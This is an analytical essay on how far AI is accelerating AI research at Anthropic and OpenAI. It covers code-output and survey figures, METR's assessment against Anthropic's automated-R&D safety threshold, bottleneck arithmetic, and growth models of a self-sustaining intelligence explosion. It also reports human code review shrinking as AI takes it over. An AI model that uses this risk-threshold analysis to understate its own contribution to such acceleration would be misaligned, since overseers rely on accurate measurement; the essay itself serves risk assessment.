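At Anthropic, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Output per engineer was flat from 2021 to 2024, began to climb in 2025 when Claude could run code itself, and climbed faster in 2026. Anthropic thinks the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the real productivity gain, since lines of code measure quantity, not quality.

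Some of the extra code is also work that nobody would have done before. In April 2026, Claude shipped more than 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors by a factor of 1,000, and the engineer overseeing the work estimated that a person would have needed four years to do it. Anthropic would probably never have assigned an engineer to it for four years, so counting the fixes as four years saved overstates their value.

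On the narrower step of making the code that trains a small model run faster, the speedup achieved by Anthropic's best model rose from about 3x in May 2025 to 52x in April 2026. Research progress as a whole did not accelerate by a similar amount over those eleven months.

Staff also report large gains. In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 people on its research teams, and the median respondent reported producing about four times as much as they would have without AI. Anthropic expects that the true gain was somewhat lower. By autumn, users of the company's most capable internal model estimated their gain at about 12x on average, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* That was double what staff had reported a few months earlier with an older model, Mythos 5.

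There are good reasons to discount such polls. In May, METR (2026) judged that an earlier survey of Anthropic staff on model use provided little evidence about overall risk. It criticised the sample size, the coarse questions and the framing, and pointed to its own research on how hard it is to get calibrated answers to questions like these. The trend from 4x to 12x may be more reliable than either number, but only if people's biases stayed the same. The accuracy of such reports matters beyond one company because Cunningham and colleagues use similar reported gains to estimate that AI's feedback on AI research is not yet self-sustaining.

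OpenAI counts agent time instead. By mid-August 2026, agents in its research organisation ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work, up from less than one before June. If an agent's day were worth as much as a person's, the organisation would have had about four times the labour of its staff alone.

But over six months, more than half of the agents' successes on tasks that would take a person four to eight hours still involved at least one human intervention. Failures probably take up more of researchers' time than interventions do. Suppose a task would take a researcher three hours, briefing and correcting the agent takes half an hour, and the researcher redoes the task whenever the agent fails. OpenAI later estimated that agents succeeded on 23% of tasks of about this length in March. At that rate, the researcher spends 2.8 hours per task on average and saves almost no time.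 At October's 46%, the average is 2.1 hours, a speedup of 1.4x.

Agents seem to have removed one human bottleneck at OpenAI. Several teams held office hours for researchers whose experiments had broken, but attendance fell during 2026 and one team stopped holding them. Posts in a main internal support channel also fell. OpenAI hasn't published a figure for the speed of its research as a whole, and it expects overall progress to lag behind the measures it does publish.

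### Progress as a whole at Anthropic

Anthropic has a reason to estimate overall progress because its safety policy includes a threshold for it. According to Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, the threshold requires that the company observe or expect two years of progress at its baseline pace within one year. It must also be plausible that automation accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, and further acceleration must look likely. Like the models in earlier sections, the policy distinguishes doubling the pace of progress from doubling researchers' productivity.

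Companies publish a system card with each new model, describing its abilities and risks. In the card for Claude Opus 5 in July 2026, Anthropic judged that the model did not cross the threshold. It reached the same conclusion about Claude Opus 5.5 in that model's *System Card* (2026), published on 22 September. Although engineers were merging eight times as much code, the company's internal measures showed no sustained 2x acceleration in progress caused by AI, and the model was far from able to replace the company's research scientists and engineers.

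The most detailed outside check is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR spent 11 weeks examining benchmark results for released and unreleased models, training compute, staffing and surveys, and interviewing about 15 employees. METR's main measure was Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

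| Estimate of Anthropic's pace relative to its earlier pace | Speedup |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's August risk report | Less than 2x |
| METR's calculation from the private version of that report | 1.97x |
| Opus 5.5 system card, as thezvi reports it | At least 1.5x |
| A later card for a Haiku model, as thezvi reports it | About 1.7x |
| METR's main estimate for the period since October 2025 | 1.9x (95% interval 1.5x to 2.8x) |
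| METR, with other ways of analysing the benchmarks | 1.1x to 2.9x |
| METR, with other companies' models included | 1.4x |

The estimates vary widely, and the measure itself has problems. Benchmarks mostly consist of tasks with clear answers, and AI may be improving faster at these than at messier work. The estimate also depends on unreleased models. thezvi concedes that someone looking only at public models could argue for a single jump with Claude Mythos and an otherwise constant pace. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check how METR weighed it. Still, all of these figures are far below 8x.

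METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, and thinks other factors played a larger role in late 2025. The current pace is 1.9 times the old one, so AI would account for about 0.7 of the 0.9 increase, a speedup of roughly 1.7x.

Whether Anthropic has crossed its threshold is therefore a close call. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) calls it plausible that Anthropic's models had done so by 15 July, although Zinner adds that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic lean the other way. On 10 November, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold, based on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress rather than on what it had observed from current models. A day earlier, in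 the card for Mythos 5.2, it had judged that this model did not meet the threshold, but called the assessment uncertain. The measured speedup remains a little under 2x.

Comparing the 1.9x speedup with the 12x in the latest poll would exaggerate the gap, because a finished model's scores reflect research done months earlier with weaker tools. The 1.9x is also an average since October 2025, so it is fairer to compare it with the 4x and 8x figures from the first half of 2026.

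### From capabilities to research speed

In the models, research speed means the rate of algorithmic progress, whereas METR estimated how fast AI capabilities improve. Capabilities also improve because companies train with more compute. If the gains from compute continued at their old pace, algorithmic progress must have sped up by more than capability progress did.

Tadepalli attributes 46% of the growth in METR's time horizons to better algorithms. If the same share applies to the capabilities index, the other 54% of the old pace came from compute and did not speed up. A 1.7x gain in the pace of capabilities growth then requires 0.54 + 0.46x = 1.7, where x is the speedup of algorithmic progress. That speedup is about 2.5x, or 2.6x without rounding the 1.7x. With METR's estimate that includes other companies' models, the algorithmic speedup would be only 1.7x, if AI again accounts for 80%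 of the gain.

The conversion is rough, since Tadepalli's share comes from a different measure. It also assumes that the gains from better algorithms and more compute add up, which is doubtful for algorithms that only help at large scale. But it means we can't conclude from Anthropic's September verdict that research itself sped up less than twofold, because capabilities could improve just under twice as fast while algorithms improve about three times as fast.

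### Ordinary software

Software companies have been through a similar change, and outside researchers can study them more easily. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers a mid-sized business software company. In June 2025, its chief technology officer announced that AI should double engineers' output within a year. Output was measured in merged pull requests, which are sets of code changes that a developer submits for others to check and accept. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

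The company reached that point in the tenth month. A developer's output rose by about 12% when they started using AI, then kept rising as they used it more. Strict controls for changes that affected everyone in the same month reduced the estimated gain from 2x to about 1.5x. Longer hours account for at most a fifth of the gain, and the added pull requests were larger than before, so developers weren't just splitting their work into smaller pieces. The gain was mostly in newer parts of the codebase, with very little in the oldest.

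Each code reviewer handled about twice as many pull requests, the share of pull requests that a human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and people increasingly approved changes without comment. Automated review soon covered more pull requests than human review did. Human review would have been the bottleneck if the company had kept its old standard, but it relaxed the standard and used software for more of the checking. Developers did not revert or fix merged code more often than before, which suggests that little went wrong, at least of the kind that people notice soon after merging.

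He and colleagues couldn't randomise who used AI, and early adopters were already far more productive than other developers. They therefore compared each developer with their own past, but they still can't determine the exact size of the effect. The company was also an unusually favourable case, with no limits on how much AI its developers used. He and colleagues review earlier studies that found gains of 21% to 56% on isolated tasks in controlled experiments, but a 19% slowdown among experienced open-source developers.

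Human review also declined in a larger sample. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers between 54,000 and 162,000 merged pull requests per quarter. Over the period, human reviewers left fewer comments per line on all types of code, including code without detectable AI use. In early 2024, people reviewed about half of the pull requests from developers classified as "fleet operators". That share later fell below 30%, or to about 40% among projects that stayed active throughout. The effect of AI on the review of other pull requests is less clear. People reviewed a smaller share of the AI-written ones, with a median gap of 8 percentage points, but the gap disappears when the data are weighted by contributor.

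Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found the gap the models predict in ordinary software too. AI raised coding activity by as much as 180%, but releases by only 30%. Under Amdahl's formula, a 2.8x gain on coding, the top figure, and a 1.3x gain on releases imply that about 64% of the work behind a release didn't speed up. But releases vary in size, so if teams put more into each one, the number of releases understates the gain.

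Neither study concerns AI research, but both are useful comparisons because ordinary software rarely needs weeks of computer time to show whether an idea works. Large coding gains led to smaller gains in finished products at companies where experiment compute can't have been the main obstacle, so the same pattern at an AI company is not evidence of a compute shortage.

### Open research questions

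Research projects with no ready-made score are a test of whether AI can do more than write code. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents two open research questions from unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both results. This suggests that judgement was the bottleneck, since neither coding nor computing power stopped the agents from finishing. But there were only two cases, and people who have already answered a question may judge other answers harshly.

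Anthropic reported an apparently opposite result in April 2026, when its agents worked on whether a weaker AI model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two researchers had recovered about 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible scores in about a week. The agents recovered 97%, using 800 cumulative hours and about $18,000 of compute. However, people, not the agents, had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

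Anthropic also tested Claude's judgement in real research sessions. It took 129 moments when a researcher had made a wrong turn, showed Claude only the work up to that point, and asked for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which knew how the session had ended, judged whether Claude's suggestion or the researcher's choice was better. It preferred the best model's suggestion in 51% of cases in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. In a separate set of 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

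The two results have to be combined to be informative about a whole project. If a researcher takes a wrong turn at one decision in five, a model that made every decision would improve on the researcher at about 29% of them. At the rest, it would do no better and often worse. Its advice is most useful to someone who can already tell which decisions are going wrong, which is part of the judgement that the agents in the study by Kirgis and colleagues seem to have lacked.

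### How much of the work stayed slow

Amdahl's law also works backwards. Suppose AI makes some steps s times faster, leaves the others alone, and makes the whole project S times faster. The share of the original time taken by the untouched steps is then

untouched share = (1/S − 1/s) / (1 − 1/s)

For s = 8 and S = 2, this is (0.5 − 0.125)/0.875, or 43%. The next table uses Anthropic's figures for s and the range of estimates of S given above.

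| Speedup of the steps AI helps with | Whole: 1.5x | 1.7x | 2.0x | 2.6x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4x (poll in March) | 56% | 45% | 33% | 18% |
| 8x (merged code) | 62% | 53% | 43% | 30% |
| 12x (latest poll) | 64% | 55% | 45% | 33% |
| Unlimited | 67% | 59% | 50% | 38% |

If research sped up by less than 2x while the steps AI helps with became 8x faster, more than 43% of the original time went to steps that AI didn't help with. Raising the coding speedup from 8x to unlimited adds at most eight percentage points to this share in any column, so it matters little that lines of code exaggerate productivity, provided the true gain is still large. The definition of research matters much more. If the right overall speedup is the 2.6x for algorithms alone, the share at 8x falls to 30%.

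In the four-step project from earlier, making coding 8x faster, ideas 1.5x and analysis 3x cuts the total time from 100 days to 56, a speedup of 1.8x. The project's ceiling was 2.5x, so a true speedup of 2.6x would mean that experiments took less than 40% of the time, or that something made them faster too, such as better training code or more chips. The example's day counts are invented, so its agreement with METR's estimate is not evidence that they are realistic.

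An economic version of the calculation gives similar results. METR's Thomas Kwa argues that 8x as much code per day implies that coding agents alone make individual researchers more than twice as productive. If coding takes half of researchers' time, the flat model described earlier gives a gain of 2.83x. But if experiments make up half of the research budget, σ is 0.5 and compute is fixed, a 2.83x gain in researchers' productivity speeds up research as a whole by only about 1.5x. Kwa's claim is therefore compatible with an overall gain below 2x.

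### Which step is the slow one

None of this shows what the steps that AI hasn't sped up are. If AI makes half of a 100-day project 8x faster and doesn't speed up the other half, the project takes about 56 days, whatever the slow half consists of. The next table shows how much a further improvement would help, depending on what the slow steps are.

| What fills the slow 50 days | Speedup now | If experiments also finish twice as fast | If review and judgement also go twice as fast |
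|---|---|---|---|
| Only experiments | 1.8x | 3.2x | 1.8x |
| Half experiments, half review and judgement | 1.8x | 2.3x | 2.3x |
| Only review and judgement | 1.8x | 1.8x | 3.2x |

The speedup so far is the same in all three rows, but faster chips would help a great deal in the top row and not at all in the bottom one. Only evidence about which steps have work waiting can distinguish the three cases.

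The most direct evidence of a bottleneck is for human review. Anthropic reports it as a new bottleneck, and He and colleagues measured the doubled review load. It may also be the easiest to relieve, because companies are already handing review to AI, although nobody knows how much they lose as a result. The evidence that judgement is a bottleneck is weaker but consistent. It comes from Kirgis and colleagues, Anthropic's test of next steps, and METR's conclusion that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training. Anthropic also reports that its staff now produce far more ideas, initiatives and tools than it has the capacity to pursue. This is consistent with a shortage of judgement, of people to follow up, or of computers.

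The best sign of a compute shortage is that OpenAI's researchers quickly moved compute to other models when the company restricted Astra in August. They evidently had other runs worth doing. But a company rarely leaves expensive chips idle, so we can't tell whether those runs were nearly as valuable as the ones they replaced. OpenAI lists compute as a limiting factor that may become more important as other bottlenecks shrink. The record number of experiments per experimenter in August would be surprising under a severe shortage, but growth in OpenAI's compute could explain it.

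Whitfill and Cunningham, commenting on their joint paper about self-improving AI, don't find the evidence for any one bottleneck overwhelming. Company records of how long finished code waits for review, and how long experiments that are ready to run wait for chips, would narrow the question a good deal. If the wait for chips grew during 2026 while the wait for review shrank, compute would have started to limit the pace of research. If chips sat idle while code waited for approval, human review would be the slow step, and buying more computers wouldn't fix it.

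## How the bottleneck changes as automation proceeds

The ceilings and speedups so far describe a company whose AI stays as good as it is today. In practice, faster research produces better AI, which makes research faster still. But ideas also get harder to find, because researchers use up the easy improvements first. Chan and colleagues note that in computer hardware, agriculture and drug development, it has taken more and more research labour to keep up the same rate of progress. AI progress accelerates if the feedback is stronger than this drag and slows down if it is weaker. The balance can also change, because a different step may limit research in three years than limits it today.

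### Steady growth from steady automation

In Aghion, Jones and Jones's model, growth settles at a constant rate, rather than accelerating or stagnating, if each year machines take over a constant fraction of the tasks that people still do.

At σ = 0.5, the ceiling is 1/(1−α)². If AI takes over a fifth of the remaining tasks every year, the ceiling rises by a factor of 1/0.8², or 56%, each year, even though that fifth shrinks from 20% of all tasks in the first year to less than 3% in the tenth. In general, the ceiling grows at the rate x/(1−σ), where x is the rate at which the human share of tasks shrinks. Jones and Tonetti derive the same expression for automation's contribution to economic growth.

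Each task that machines take over shifts spending from people to machines. As machine work gets cheaper, the Baumol effect shifts spending back toward people. At a constant rate of automation, the two effects cancel out and machines' share of spending stays the same. This could explain why growth and capital owners' share of income stayed steady through decades of automation.

The result depends on the supply of machine work continuing to grow. In an economy, it grows because people invest part of their output in new machines. A company with a fixed stock of chips can get more AI labour only by making its AI more efficient.

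### Two conditions for lasting acceleration

Tadepalli asks when AI progress would keep accelerating with a fixed staff and fixed compute, which he calls a software intelligence explosion. He writes A for the level of AI technology, which grows at the rate

growth rate of A = δ·R^λ·A^(−β)

where R is research output and δ is a constant. The other symbols are:

- λ is the exponent, introduced earlier, that allows for duplicated work. Doubling R multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ.
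- β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. A 1% higher A lowers the growth rate by β percent.
- η measures efficiency. A 1% higher A gets η percent more AI labour out of the same chips.
- μ measures capability. A 1% higher A shrinks the share of tasks left to people by μ percent.
- σ is, as before, the elasticity of substitution between tasks.

Progress keeps accelerating only if both of these ratios are above 1:

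r_E = λη/β

r_C = λμ/((1−σ)β)

The efficiency ratio r_E is how many times AI labour doubles each time cumulative research doubles. The capability ratio r_C is how many times the ceiling set by the remaining human tasks doubles over the same period.

Both conditions follow from two limits on research output, which can't exceed either the total labour of people and AI, L + X, or the ceiling. As technology improves, X grows in proportion to A^η and the ceiling in proportion to A^(μ/(1−σ)). In the long run, research output grows at the slower of these two rates, and progress accelerates only if that rate is faster than the growth in the difficulty of finding new ideas.

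Learning new tasks can't make up for a lack of efficiency gains, or vice versa. If AI learns new tasks too slowly, the work that only humans can do limits research. The fixed size of the AI workforce becomes the limit if AI gets no more efficient.

The next table follows a company whose AI can at first do 26% of the cognitive tasks and supplies ten times as much labour as the staff. Each later row represents one more doubling of METR's time horizon, which in Tadepalli's baseline leaves people with 40% of the tasks they had in the row before. His baseline also implies that better software doubles AI labour in about the same time as the horizon doubles. σ is 0.5, and the last column adds a fixed number of experiments with a starting share of one half.

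| Doublings of the horizon | Tasks left to people | AI labour relative to staff | Cognitive output relative to the start | Gain in cognitive output from 1% more people | Research speed with fixed experiments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 74% | 10x | 1x | 0.99% | 1.0x |
| 1 | 30% | 20x | 4.9x | 0.78% | 1.7x |
| 2 | 12% | 40x | 16x | 0.43% | 1.9x |
| 3 | 5% | 80x | 41x | 0.17% | 1.95x |
| 4 | 2% | 160x | 87x | 0.06% | 1.98x |
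| 5 | 0.8% | 320x | 177x | 0.02% | 1.99x |

Staff numbers are the bottleneck at the start, but after three doublings AI labour limits cognitive output far more. From then on, output grows only slightly faster than AI labour. If AI labour had stayed at ten times the staff, cognitive output would have stopped growing at about 6 times its starting level.

With fixed experiments, the company gets most of its possible speedup from the first doubling. Later doublings multiply cognitive output by another factor of 36 but make research only 1.2 times as fast as it was after the first, because the bottleneck has moved from people to computers.

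### Estimating the two ratios

Tadepalli calculates the ratios r_E and r_C without separate values for λ, β, η and μ. If progress was steady over some period, growth in research inputs must have just offset the growing difficulty of ideas. Each ratio then equals an observable growth rate divided by the growth rate of research inputs. He estimates that each year AI became about 2.5 times as efficient at fixed tasks, while research staff grew by a factor of about 2.4. The logarithms of these factors are 0.92 and 0.86, so r_E is 0.92/0.86, or 1.07. For capability, he uses the time-horizon method, which gives an r_C of 3.45.

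An r_E of 1.07 implies only a slight acceleration. By his formula, each doubling of cumulative research would take about 5% less time than the last. If the first doubling took a year, the model would reach infinite technology after about 21 years, compared with about 3.4 years for an r_E of 1.5.

Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn from ranges he considers plausible. Both conditions held in 49% of them, only the capability condition in 37%, only the efficiency condition in 7%, and neither in 7%. He cautions that the 49% is not the probability of an intelligence explosion, because it depends on the ranges he chose. He puts more trust in the finding that efficiency was the lower of the two ratios in 80% of the simulations.

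That finding rests on four widely differing estimates of efficiency progress. Prices of open models suggest a 3.2-fold gain a year, while innovations that help equally at every scale give only about 9%, which would put r_E at 0.1. The price data cover only April 2024 to November 2025, but he measures staff growth largely from late 2022. He calculates that knowing the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome. None of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress produced an explosion, compared with 85% of those in the fastest fifth.

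The capability estimate has more room for error. If the tail index k, which determines how much work each horizon doubling automates, were at its lowest value of 0.52, r_C would still be about 1.4. If σ were 0, r_C would be about 1.3. It would fall below the threshold, to 0.54, only if both were true.

Anthropic's automation index provides a separate check. If we count only the work that Claude leads as automated, the human share fell from at least 99% to 74% between February and August 2026, a decline of about 44% a year. With the same σ, growth in research staff and deduction for growing compute, r_C is about 0.8. A six-month trend in a rough index doesn't overturn the higher estimate of 3.45, but it makes the capability condition look less safe.

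### A third condition for experiments

Tadepalli's model leaves out experiment compute, which he calls "one of the biggest potential bottlenecks", but his method extends to it easily. If thinking can't replace experiments, then in the long run research output can't grow faster than the number of informative experiments. With a fixed stock of computers, that number grows only as fast as better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs. Dividing this rate by the growth rate of research inputs gives a third ratio, which also has to be above 1.

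The result depends on which experiments researchers learn from. According to one of the estimates Tadepalli uses, the compute needed to train a language model to a fixed level of performance halved about every 8.4 months between 2012 and 2023.

| What makes an experiment informative | Third ratio |
|---|---|
| Small experiments stay as informative as ever | 1.15 |
| In between, with informative experiments growing as the square root of efficiency | 0.58 |
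| Only near-frontier experiments count | 0 |

Progress could keep accelerating only in the top row, and only by a small margin. In the middle row, experiments would limit progress more than people or inference compute. The figures are rough because the growth rate of research inputs counts staff but not experiments. Chan and colleagues likewise conclude that the limited data rule out a software-driven explosion if experiments need proportionally more compute as frontier training runs grow, but they consider that condition unsettled.

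### Why other models disagree

A company's compute can grow over time. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models several research sectors that improve one another, with higher output paying for more research. Suppose a 1% improvement in software speeds up software research by 0.6%, and the same is true of hardware. Progress in either sector alone would slow down, because a 1% improvement must speed up research by more than 1% for progress to accelerate. But if each 1% improvement also speeds up research in the other sector by 0.5%, a 1% improvement in both speeds up research in each by 1.1%, and progress accelerates.

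In their simulation, fully automating software research and 5% of the work in other sectors leads to infinite output within six years. They find that this result still holds with bottlenecks if AI takes over tasks fast enough, which is similar to what Tadepalli's capability condition requires. More chips would relieve a shortage of experiments, but Chan and colleagues point out that better hardware takes years of manufacturing and construction, whereas a company can use better software almost immediately.

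Jones and Tonetti simulate the whole economy with σ at 0.3 and get much slower acceleration. In the version based on past American business, the human share of tasks shrinks by 1.7% a year at first, and economic growth rises from 2% to only 2.5% by 2075. If the whole economy automated like the computer industry, the share would shrink by 4% a year at first, and incomes would become infinite around 2060 unless some essential tasks always needed people.

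In their model, it matters a great deal whether people keep some tasks permanently. If machines became infinitely good at 95% of tasks and people kept the other 5%, output would rise about 3.6-fold, and growth would then fall to the rate at which people improve at the remaining tasks. Tadepalli rules this out by assuming that the human share of tasks keeps shrinking towards zero. Even if AI did all the thinking, a fixed number of experiments would limit research in the same way as the 5% of tasks that people keep permanently.

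The lower σ explains little of the disagreement. With σ at 0.3, Tadepalli's r_C would still be about 1.9. The speed of automation matters far more, because in his baseline better software alone shrinks the human share by 69% a year. Anthropic's index is much closer to that 69% rate than to 4%. But automating one company's research is easier than automating a whole economy, which includes care work and building repairs.

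Cunningham and colleagues don't need a list of tasks. They multiply three quantities and ask whether the product is above 1:

- the growth of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth of research effort, which they put at about 1 because both roughly tripled each year;
- the increase in research productivity from one more point on the Epoch Capabilities Index;
- the number of index points gained from better algorithms, about 6.5 for each unit of logarithmic growth in efficiency.

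The product is above 1 if one more index point makes research at least 15% more productive, since 1/6.5 is about 0.15. An estimate based on AI engineers' reports of their own productivity puts the actual gain at about 9% per point since the launch of coding agents. If algorithms become three times as efficient, the index rises by about 7 points, which at 9% each multiply research effort by 1.9. Tripling efficiency again takes three times the research effort, so progress slows unless the company adds people or computers. Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point has been rising and may reach the threshold soon, and Chan and colleagues agree that newer systems are probably getting close to it.

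The threshold is uncertain because it depends on how fast algorithms have improved. The next table keeps growth in research effort at threefold a year but uses other estimates of algorithmic progress that Cunningham and colleagues cite.

| Estimate of algorithmic progress | Gain in efficiency per year | Threshold per index point |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining, at small scale | 1.5x | 42% |
| Pretraining, at frontier scale | 2.5x | 18% |
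| Their central value | 3x | 15% |
| All methods, lower estimate | 3.5x | 13% |
| All methods, higher estimate | 10x | 7% |

At a gain of 9%, the product is above 1 only in the bottom row. So whether progress already sustains itself depends on both how much AI helps today and which estimate of past progress is right.

The 9% is also uncertain because it rests on self-reports. Cunningham and colleagues suggest another way to estimate the gain, which is to multiply inference's share of research spending by the extra inference compute that one index point is worth, about 15% to 30%. By this method, a 15% gain would require inference to take at least half of research spending. If it takes only a few percent, as the figures for OpenAI suggested, the gain per point is about 1%. The gap between this estimate and the self-reports means that either staff exaggerate or companies spend far less on agents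 than the agents are worth, which is plausible while adoption is still growing quickly. The feedback also weakens if inference's share falls as AI gets more efficient, unless AI keeps taking on new tasks.

| Model | Computing power | How fast AI takes over human tasks | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tadepalli | Fixed, and no experiments needed | 69% of the remainder a year, from software alone | Baseline just above the threshold |
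| Davidson and colleagues | Grows as output pays for research | All of software research, 5% of other sectors | Explosive growth within six years |
| Jones and Tonetti | Grows with the economy | 1.7% or 4% of the remainder a year at first | Slow acceleration, or infinite incomes around 2060 |
| Cunningham and colleagues | Fixed | No task list; uses staff productivity | 9% against a threshold of 15% |

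Leaving out experiments may explain much of the gap between the top and bottom rows. At Tadepalli's rates, software alone doubles the time horizon in a little over nine months. Based on Cunningham and colleagues' figures, better algorithms add about 5.6 index points in that time. In the example company, the first doubling multiplies cognitive output by 4.9, a gain of about 28% per index point. With experiments included, research goes only 1.7 times as fast, and the gain falls to about 9%. The close match is partly luck, because the company's starting values are illustrative. If experiments start with between a third and two thirds of the budget, the gain ranges from about 14% to 6%, still below the threshold.

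### Temporary bursts

Progress can also accelerate for a while without sustaining it. Cunningham and colleagues consider a case in which AI improves only one of two algorithms that training needs. The compute costs of the two parts add up, so overall efficiency A follows

1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

where A₁ is the efficiency of the part without AI help and A₂ that of the part with it.

Suppose each part uses half of the compute and doubles in efficiency every year. Then AI starts improving one part's efficiency eightfold a year. Overall efficiency rises 3.2-fold in the first year, 2.4-fold in the second and 2.1-fold in the third. After that it roughly doubles every year, as before, because the assisted part uses almost none of the compute and improving it further hardly matters. The company ends up about twice as efficient as it would have been without AI.

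A burst can also end because an algorithm has little room left to improve. If code already uses half of a chip's capacity, perfect code would run only twice as fast. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results take little compute to check, such as making trained models run faster, and least with new model designs, which take a lot of compute to test. The parts of research that AI doesn't speed up would then often be the ones that need the most experiment compute.

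METR estimates that Anthropic's progress has been 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, which is equally consistent with a temporary burst and a lasting acceleration. Companies could tell which it is by recording which parts of training their efficiency gains came from and whether the parts that improved fastest still use much of the compute.

### Picking the low-hanging apples

Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, explain bursts by the difficulty of the improvements. They compare possible improvements to apples on a tree. A person can reach every apple, while a cheap robot picks quickly but can only reach the low ones. Most growth models add all past progress into one number, but this model tracks which improvements are left, because the robot is much less useful when only high apples remain.

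Let q be the fraction of apples that the robot can reach. A company spends x_H on people and x_A on AI agents, who find unpicked apples at rates r_H and r_A. The fraction still on the tree is then

apples remaining = q·e^(−r_H·x_H − r_A·x_A) + (1−q)·e^(−r_H·x_H)

The agents reduce only the first term, so no amount of spending on them will get the high apples picked. The next table assumes that agents can reach 60% of the apples and find them five times as fast as people do for the same money.

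| Budget | Apples remaining with agents only | With people only | With the best mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 62% | 82% | 62% |
| 5 | 45% | 61% | 43% |
| 9 | 41% | 41% | 29% |
| 20 | 40% | 14% | 10% |

Spending the whole budget on agents achieves more than spending it all on people for budgets below 9, and less for budgets above 9. The best plan is to spend the first 3.6 units on agents, which pick five sixths of the apples they can reach, and the rest on people. Each unit spent on people then removes about a tenth of the remaining apples, just as it did before the company had agents, so the agents produce a one-time jump in progress without making later progress any faster.

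A new AI model that can make harder discoveries produces another jump. Cunningham and Shetty expect these jumps to blur into a fairly smooth trend because companies release models often and also use AI to help people work. Discoveries by people may also open up new easy discoveries for AI to make, but their theoretical model doesn't include this effect.

Decent evidence suggests that agents mostly find easy improvements. In March 2026, AI researcher Andrej Karpathy let an agent try about 700 changes to the training code of a small language model over two days. About 20 helped, and together they cut training time by around 11%. Karpathy said he had missed these changes himself, but did not consider them groundbreaking research. In a public contest to train a similar model as fast as possible, two AI-assisted entries each cut the time by about 1%, while a new training method invented by people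 cut it by 21%. These examples are from early 2026, and newer models can probably find harder improvements, but October's TasteVal submissions also contained no new components.

Cunningham and Shetty put a single agent's contribution to a well-optimised algorithm at about a week of skilled human work in one passage and around a month in another. A second run of the same agent finds much less, because the first has already found most of the improvements the agent can reach. A hundred copies therefore don't match a hundred researchers. In Tadepalli's model, by contrast, a hundred copies do a hundred times as much work as one copy on the tasks that AI can do.

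In the model, progress can still sustain itself if the improvements AI agents make extend their reach, so that they can make harder ones. With people's contribution fixed, this happens when the number of improvements in the next point of reach, multiplied by the points of reach gained from each one, is above 1. If the product is 0.6 and one generation of AI models adds 10 points of reach, the next adds 6 and the one after that 3.6, so the total never exceeds 25 points. If the product is 1.6, the second generation adds 16 points and the third about 26. Nobody knows how many improvements lie just beyond the reach of today's agents, so we can't use the model to determine which case applies.

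Cunningham and Shetty treat progress as depending only on thinking, and acknowledge that this leaves out scarce compute for experiments. But compute partly determines which improvements are easiest to find. Cunningham and Shetty expect agents to do well at improving prompts and the software around a model, where an agent can test many ideas with little compute. They expect less in pretraining, where testing whether a change works at scale takes a lot of compute. If researchers learned to predict the results of large training runs from small ones, agents could find more pretraining improvements, and a company could test more of them on its existing computers.
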